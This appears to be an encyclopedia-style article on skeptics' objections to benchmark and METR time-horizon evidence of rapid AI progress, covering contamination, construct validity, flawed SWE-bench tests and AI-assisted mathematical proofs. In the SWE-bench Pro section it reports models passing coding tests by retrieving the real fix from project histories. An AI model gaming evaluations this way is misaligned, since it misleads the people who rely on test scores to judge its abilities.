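# Skeptic objections to benchmark and task-horizon evidence of rapid AI progress

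## The evidence and the people who dispute it

The case that artificial intelligence is advancing fast rests largely on two kinds of measurement. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The "time horizon" chart from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Results on both have risen steeply. Skeptics reply that scores can rise without a matching rise in ability, and that the time horizon overstates how much work AI can do unsupervised. Some skeptics think the models themselves are overrated, while others accept that the models are improving quickly and doubt only that the economy will change at the same speed.

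### How a benchmark produces a score

Most benchmarks for language models work like an exam. A tester gives each model the same instructions and questions and compares its answers with a key. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. Testers favor questions with short, definite answers because a program can grade them automatically. For programming tasks, the program typically runs a set of software tests on the model's code. The result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, so one model can have several scores on the same benchmark.

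*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in the hummingbird supports, and another asks for the closed syllables in a verse of a Hebrew psalm. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require an exact short answer. A second language model marks the answers, so a fraction and the equivalent decimal both count as correct.

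Phan and colleagues built the exam because older tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that the tests no longer separated them. Those models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test that had once been hard for AI models. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, has since become saturated too. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 94% for Anthropic's new models and noted that the company considered the test saturated. Saturation hides progress because even a much better model can gain only a few points.

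Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, can make a score overstate the model's skill. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also public. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to work it out. Phan and colleagues asked for original questions that a web search would not answer. They also kept a private set of questions, because a model that does much better on the public set has probably learned the public questions.

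Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen very fast. In early 2025 the best result on the full exam was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. Two models that could not read images scored 8.5% and 13.4%, but only on the text questions. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on reasoning tests, put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in February 2026. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

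Two things exaggerate the rise in scores a little. First, the exam's makers kept only questions that the leading models of the day had failed, so the first scores were low partly by design. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small movements near zero. Second, the models of 2025 answered from a standard prompt, while Fable 5.2 had tools. A web summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on such a site. If tools add about eight points, they explain only a small part of the 66-point rise.

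### From a score to real output

A score on an exam is of little interest in itself. People cite it because they take it as a sign of something larger, and the argument from one to the other has four links:

1. A high score shows skill on the test.
2. Skill on the test shows general ability.
3. General ability shows a capacity for unsupervised work.
4. The capacity for unsupervised work shows up in real output, such as finished projects and higher productivity.

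A model can score well on Humanity's Last Exam without being able to work unsupervised or having much effect on a workplace. If Fable 5.2 had seen none of the questions before and earned its 74.2% honestly, the score would show real skill at closed academic questions. But Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions of this type but would not alone suggest an ability to do research autonomously. Unsupervised work also requires a model to notice when it is wrong, and the models of early 2025 were very bad at this. When Phan and colleagues asked them to state their confidence in each answer, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was over 70 percentage points. A model that improved at both autonomous research and noticing its errors might still change little in an office whose staff did not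 use it, or whose rules required a person to check every page.

Each objection disputes one link in the benchmark argument for rapid AI progress, so settling one does not settle the others. An evaluator who proves that contamination did not affect a score has answered only the memorization objection. If skeptics showed that exam skill is a poor guide to general ability, the benchmark argument would fail, but AI could still be advancing quickly, and a study of real workplaces could show this without any benchmark.

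### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI systems could become dangerous. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports a figure of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The journalist Derek Thompson noted that METR put Anthropic's latest model at more than 14 hours in February 2026. The measure is appealing because hours of work mean more to most people than a percentage on an exam, so interpreting the result seems to take fewer inferences.

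A METR staff member who is one of the time-horizon method's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. A time horizon of several hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person that long, not that it can work alone for several hours. The model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

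The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Pooling makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one test, though a flaw that many benchmarks share will remain in the index. Nguyen and Fithian also object that a point on the index, unlike an hour of human work, has no everyday meaning.

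The testing company Artificial Analysis also publishes a combined score, the Intelligence Index, alongside price and speed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 points, the highest of 74 models. The median for comparable models is 40. Each task in the index took the model 44 minutes on average and cost $26.54.

### The skeptics

Gary Marcus, an emeritus cognitive scientist at New York University, is probably the most visible critic. He mainly objects to inferring general ability from skill on tests. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, answered a *Nature* essay claiming that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, already exists. Marcus wrote that people who make such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. His *Misplaced panic over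 AI progress* responded to a wave of alarm over the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos on METR's chart. In a post on X, he stressed that the chart covers only software tasks and uses a success rate of 50%, "Not 100 or 99 or even 90." Futurism reported his argument that AI will not take people's jobs any time soon. He has also made forecasts with specific dates, which others can check.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that benchmarks measure progress in methods, which people mistake for progress in applications. Their example, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), is the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of test-takers, but this reveals little about whether it can practice law, because the exam favors subject knowledge over practical skills that are harder to test. This is a problem of construct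 validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability, reliability and adoption. Capability is what a model can do at all, and reliability is how consistently it does it. In a set of lecture slides, Narayanan lists the gap between the two among the reasons why tests of models do not show whether products are useful. Adoption is slower still. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with legal research, where a developer creates a new language model, someone builds a research tool on it, and law firms must then be persuaded to use the tool. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their first release. Use rose sharply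 only when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to switch to them automatically.

Rising benchmark scores are not evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They chided readers who came round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. They also reject the label "AI skeptics" and compare AI to electricity. An opponent's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, agrees that benchmarks do not always measure usefulness, that capability runs ahead of reliability, and that safety-critical fields adopt new tools slowly, but it objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much AI will matter. The two sides disagree mainly about how far greater capability can itself remove the obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the obstacles lie outside the technology, in institutions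 and law, and they cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a more radical objection. She doubts that "general ability" names anything these tests could measure. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" covers unrelated technologies, from protein-structure prediction to chess programs. She writes that researchers presented the size of ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures, and the variety of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, as stand-ins for generality, and that others accepted them. Her description of AI as a group of separate, purpose-built systems fits older programs better than current language models. Anthropic lists results for Fable 5.2 in programming, chart reading and simulated robotics, all from one model. Bender,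 however, rejects long lists of tests as proof of generality.

Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, shares much of this view. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) dismissed a series of company announcements about hacking and mathematics, arguing that the hacking incidents were due to poor security and that the mathematical results were less new than they seemed. Later results are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

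Other critics focus on particular measurements. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's human completion times are too unreliable to support its chart, and he would discard the chart. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, are milder critics who propose better estimates from METR's data and do not dispute the exponential growth. Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, compares results on automatically graded tasks with results on real work.

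### Why the dispute matters

People cite the same charts to argue for investing in AI and to raise alarm about it. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer chips' power, and they presume that the chart has persuaded many people of AI's future returns. They also cite the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who likened it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. They credit the chart with helping to start a campaign to slow AI down, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. An error in the measurements would mislead both investors and campaigners, and some critics think that people who forecast an economic boom and people who forecast catastrophe are making the same mistake. In their book *The AI Con*, Bender and the researcher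 Alex Hanna call the two camps sides of the same coin. A review in Scroll.in summarizes their argument as saying that both camps have an almost religious faith in what the technology can do, which draws attention away from the harm it already causes.

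## Test answers in the training data

A high test score shows skill only if the model has not already seen the answers. Some skeptics argue that models often have seen them in training, a problem called contamination, and that part of the rise in scores therefore comes from memorization. There is strong evidence that answers have leaked into training data, especially for programming tests. However, leaks usually affect scores less than one would expect from the number of leaked answers, and they cannot explain the newest results in mathematics.

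### How answers get into a model

Test answers enter training data most directly through a public copy of the test, and some tests consist of material that was public before the test existed. SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers had already fixed in popular open-source projects. The bug reports, discussions and fixes are all on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) point out in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that GitHub code features prominently in the training data of several language models, including Meta's LLaMA and Google's PaLM.

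People also spread answers by posting them online, as they do on the Art of Problem Solving forums after a mathematics competition. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues used such posts to write a marking guide for the 2025 US olympiad. A model trained a few months later on data that included the forums could have learned worked answers to the same problems.

To keep test material out of the training data, developers usually delete any text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). This filter catches copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Some developers also compare texts by meaning, but then they have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match.

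Answers can get past both filters in synthetic data, which is training text written by another AI model. If an older model has memorized a benchmark problem and a developer asks it for practice problems, it may produce the same problem with new names and numbers. A new model trained on these problems then learns the solution, even though its developer never downloaded the benchmark.

Training adjusts a model to predict the next piece of text, and passages that appear many times in the training data affect it most. A model may therefore be able to reproduce a widely copied answer word for word. A model that has memorized only which file contained a bug, or what the programmers called the new function, still has a much easier task than one working from the bug report alone.

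### What a leak adds to a score

If a model has memorized 30% of a test's questions and can solve 60% of the others, its score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, so the leak adds 12 percentage points to its true skill of 60%. In general, a model with memorized share *m* and true skill *s* scores *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*, and the leak adds *m*(1 − *s*). The same leak would add only three points for a model with a true skill of 90%, because that model would have solved most of the memorized questions anyway. The formula assumes the memorized questions are as hard as the rest. If they are harder, the leak adds more.

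Memorized test answers create a false upward trend only if the memorized share grows from one model to the next. If every model has memorized the same 30% of the questions and true skill rises from 40% to 60%, the score rises from 58% to 72%, which is less than the real improvement. The memorized share can easily grow for an old public benchmark, since each new generation of models trains on a web that contains more copies and discussion of it.

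### Comparing a test with a new version

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. One method is to write a new test with questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the model scores lower on it.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, created a new test to match GSM8k, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024 the top models were scoring over 95% on GSM8k. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without AI. A second group solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any on which the answers differed. To check that the two sets matched, the team asked 19 people to pick out the one new problem among four old ones. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15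 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was perhaps slightly easier.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, but the leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Models more likely to generate the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, though the correlation was only moderate. Even the affected models could reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the strongest models had also seen GSM8k but could solve the problems without relying on memory. They noted that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and thought it unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for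 that model alone.

The new questions in a twin test never match the originals perfectly. If they are a little harder, scores fall even without contamination, and if they are a little easier, the fall understates the contamination. The twin also loses its value once it is public, so Zhang and colleagues at first kept theirs private.

In programming, testers can disguise the old tasks instead of writing new ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code and rewrote parts of it without changing how it worked. A component called QuerySet, for instance, might become LedgerSuite. The bugs themselves stayed the same, but all four models solved fewer of them:

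| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leaks | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, and rewording the bug reports caused almost none. In one case, the model submitted the same fix before and after the changes, but the number of actions it needed rose from 37 to 217 because it could no longer go straight to the right file.

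Odd names might simply make code harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but with so few solved tasks, the check could easily have missed a small effect. Some of the lost points may also have been fairly earned, since a professional programmer who knows a popular project well would also work faster with its usual names.

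### Comparing old problems with newer ones

A model cannot have memorized a problem that first appeared after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. If it does much better on older problems, memorization may be the reason.

Liang and colleagues removed functions from code files and asked models to rewrite them from little more than a bug report and the functions' names. They measured how much of the output matched the original code in runs of five tokens (short pieces of text). Claude 4 Opus matched 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks. On newer bugs from the same projects, it matched 18.2%, about the same as on unrelated benchmarks. Familiarity with the projects would have helped with the newer bugs too, so the difference suggests that the model had memorized particular solutions.

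Newer problems may also be harder. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the tasks that were newer than the model. The two sets differ in more than age, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap of almost 30 points to leaks. Most of the newer bugs that Liang and colleagues collected appeared after SWE-bench's data ended, but not necessarily after each model's training. A set of new problems also stops being new once developers train the next model.

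### Asking for the hidden answer

Liang and colleagues gave models a bug report and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing, which the models should not have been able to know. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. It still scored 70% when the researchers left out reports that named the file or contained other strong clues. On bugs from other popular projects, no model scored above 53%.

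They also showed models the lines just before a fix and asked for the next ones. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one piece of the fix exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Across four Claude models, it rose from 12.1% to 31.6%. Growing memorization could make progress look faster than it is, but some of the rise may reflect skill, because a fix can be very short and a better programmer will guess it correctly more often.

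Recitation tests can also miss what a model has memorized. A model may refuse to recite, or remember a useful fact without the exact text. A successful recitation proves exposure, but not that the model needed its memory to solve the task. Chen and colleagues fed models a bug report piece by piece and had experts look for details in the responses that the models could not have read there. More than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks showed clear signs of a leak for every model. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests. Yet disguising the tasks lowered their scores by only 6 to 14 points.

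### OpenAI gives up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that contained many vague tasks and unfair tests. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that seemed sound. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy two sets of hidden tests, one checking that the bug is fixed and the other that everything that already worked still does.

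On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

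The company audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any faults they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests checked for details that the task did not require. For example, one test required a function named "get_annotation," which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

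Some press reports got this figure wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. It audited only 138, chosen because a strong model kept failing them, so flaws were bound to be more common among them. The 362 it did not audit may also contain flawed problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate for the full set.

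Flawed tests of this kind lower scores, the opposite effect of leaked answers. A model that failed all 82 flawed problems and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only a little above the record of 80.9%, so the slow progress that OpenAI noticed may have come partly from a ceiling in the benchmark. If a test requires a function name that the task leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a better programmer without that memory would fail. Higher scores near the ceiling may therefore mostly reflect better memory of the original fixes.

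OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the record score. They may not explain that gain, because earlier models may have solved some of them too.

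OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test three models on every problem, with up to 15 rounds to find a prompt that drew out memorized material. All three could reproduce some original fixes or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one bug from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, along with the right file and function. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of a description and the exact code change from little more than the task's ID number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but not how many problems each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that leaks exist but doesn't measure how much they raised the scores.

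The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for calling the benchmark contaminated, since doing so casts doubt on rivals' results. But OpenAI also found evidence of contamination in its own model, and the academic studies of SWE-bench also suggest contamination.

### The successor also fails

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built by Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But SWE-bench Verified had a second problem besides leaks, and SWE-bench Pro had it too.

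*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement, reported an audit of 100 random tasks done with Claude's help. The most common fault was leniency: many tests hardly checked the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. In another task, the tests contained an old bug and would have failed any correct solution. In May 2026 the company Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's automatic graders had given the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was promoting a rival test, but OpenAI's own audit soon found faults in a similar share of the tasks.

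OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. AI agents and a human researcher together counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a group of software engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI retracted its recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. This time OpenAI did not suggest a replacement.

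By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many faults. Lenient tests were the main problem in only 4.1% of the tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Most of the other faults should make a task harder to pass. If models failed every task with such a fault, the best possible score would be about 75% to 77%. The actual best score was higher, so the leading models must have passed some of these tasks by guessing well, recalling the answer or finding it.

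Some models did find the answer in a project's history of changes, which may include the real fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions this way. The website gmagazine reported on a study by Cursor, a maker of coding software, in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes involved retrieving the fix. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and the project histories, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell by 20.7 points.

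Unlike contamination, copying during a test doesn't require the answer to be in the training data, and testers can prevent it. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety does so by deleting the project history and blocking GitHub, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Copying raises scores enough to change rankings but probably not enough to account for the trend. Even if the 80.3% included 14 points of copying and the 23.3% included none, the score would still have risen by about 43 points.

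Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE, a set of 113 newly written tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70% on DeepSWE, 16 points ahead of the next model, and the new results did not show that the leading models had relied on leaked answers. The switch raised GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points in the Artificial Analysis coding index. The Decoder notes that the model had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, so the old benchmark had understated this model's ability.

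### New problems from mathematics olympiads

Olympiads regularly supply new problems. In the spring of 2025, leading models were matching the best human contestants on AIME, a US competition whose problems have numerical answers. Old AIME problems are public, so contamination was an obvious suspicion. Petrov and colleagues therefore tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried all six problems four times. Four experts, all with experience at or near national-team level, marked the solutions, with two marking each one.

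Most models earned less than 5% of the 42 points, though nearly all of their solutions included a claim that the problem was solved. Of the models that predated the competition, only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 5%, with 10.3 points, or about 25%. The highest score among all 11 models was 12.6 points, by a late-May version of DeepSeek-R1. That model and two others in the top four came out after the problems did, so their training data could have included solutions.

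Skeptics could fairly cite this as a case where models with high scores did poorly on a new test. But the new test also required proofs, not just final answers. A model can reach the right number by spotting a pattern in small cases, and Petrov and colleagues often saw models do this and then assert the pattern without proof. The study therefore showed that these models could not write olympiad proofs, but it did not establish how much of their AIME success came from memory.

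The weakness did not last. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites this result. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the next olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The problems were new each year, and their solutions were not in the training data. However, an olympiad has only six problems, and a new one can resemble an old one. Human contestants also study past problems, so this familiarity is hardly an unfair advantage.

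### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem is the strictest test for contamination because there is no answer to leak. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement was the real Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs then accepted the proof.

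AI settled two other well-known problems within weeks. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Its system used an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. On December 2 Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

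No model could have recited these solutions, so the claim that language models only repeat answers from their training data is false. A weaker version of the objection still applies, because an unsolved problem can have extensive published groundwork. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had reported progress with Alpöge, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, traces their work to a research program that two other mathematicians began. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to an expert quoted in *Quanta Magazine*. Knowing this literature helps a model, just as it helps a human mathematician.

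The role people played is harder to dismiss. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) summarizes *Quanta*'s account of how Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that he steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. By contrast, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, though its model attempted about 4,000 problems to get them.

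Solving open problems also doesn't make a model's score on a contaminated benchmark reliable. A model that can find a new proof may still have gained several points on SWE-bench Verified from memorized answers. New tasks with sound tests and no access to the original fixes are better evidence of programming ability.

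## Whether test skill is general ability

A model that has never seen a test's answers may still have learned the style of the test. Students who work through past papers learn which methods come up every year and how examiners phrase questions, so their marks can improve more than their understanding of the subject. Skeptics suspect that AI developers have done something similar on a huge scale, in which case a high score would be a poor guide to how a model handles tasks that look different. Experiments from 2024 and 2025 support this suspicion, since many models did worse when familiar problems were changed slightly. But the best models of late 2026 also do well on a test designed to rule out practice, so the strongest version of the objection is now difficult to defend.

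### What a test measures

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Nobody can directly observe "reasoning" in a language model either, so researchers choose tasks that seem to require it, score the answers, and infer the ability from the scores.

GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, shows where this argument can go wrong. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, but a model must also read the problem and get the arithmetic right, so it can reason well and still fail. It can also pass without reasoning well if school problems follow a few patterns that it has learned to recognize. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) judges GSM8k a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but calls for more support for the claim that it measures "logical reasoning." The paper also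 notes that contests without calculators, such as AIME, use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME therefore doesn't show that a model can handle large numbers.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers deal with such problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out most of those. Twenty-nine specialists read the rest and answered the same questions about each of the 445 benchmarks that qualified.

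Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% drew some tasks from whatever data was readily available. Only 16% of the papers gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models, and just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

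Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability, avoid measuring other abilities along with it, choose representative tasks, state the limits of any reused material, check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, study the models' errors and explain why the test suits its purpose. Some of this is easy to do. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular format, and testers can check separately whether a model can produce it, so that a misplaced bracket isn't counted as bad reasoning.

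The review shows that many benchmark makers leave out an important part of the argument for their benchmark's validity, but a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has argued that it is. The specialists' judgments were also somewhat subjective, since two specialists reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review includes no papers after 2024, so it doesn't cover Humanity's Last Exam or METR's chart.

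### Changing the problems

Researchers can test whether a skill carries over by altering familiar problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models did worse on the new versions, by between 0.3% and 9.2%. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%, so it had not just learned the original numbers.

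The second experiment lowered accuracy much more. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and by 65.7% for the worst-affected model.

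Using irrelevant numbers looks like a habit learned from a style of test. Nearly every number in a school word problem matters, so a model that has read thousands of these problems will try to use every number it is given. Some people would probably make the same mistake in an exam. But real work is full of irrelevant details, and a model that can't ignore them is less useful than you would expect from its exam score.

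*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) varied the size of problems instead of their wording. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves while the rules stay the same. The study compared reasoning (or "thinking") models with standard models from the same companies.

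On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used less text. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail at larger puzzle sizes than standard models but run into the same basic limit.

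Lawsen (2025), in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test. Lawsen, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main points:

- The models had to write out every move, and a 15-disk tower takes 32,767 of them. Some models stopped early and explained that the pattern continued, which the grading program counted as failure. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote one that worked.
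- Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small. The models still got no credit.
- The length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi is long, but a simple rule gives every move, while a much shorter river-crossing puzzle can require a real search.

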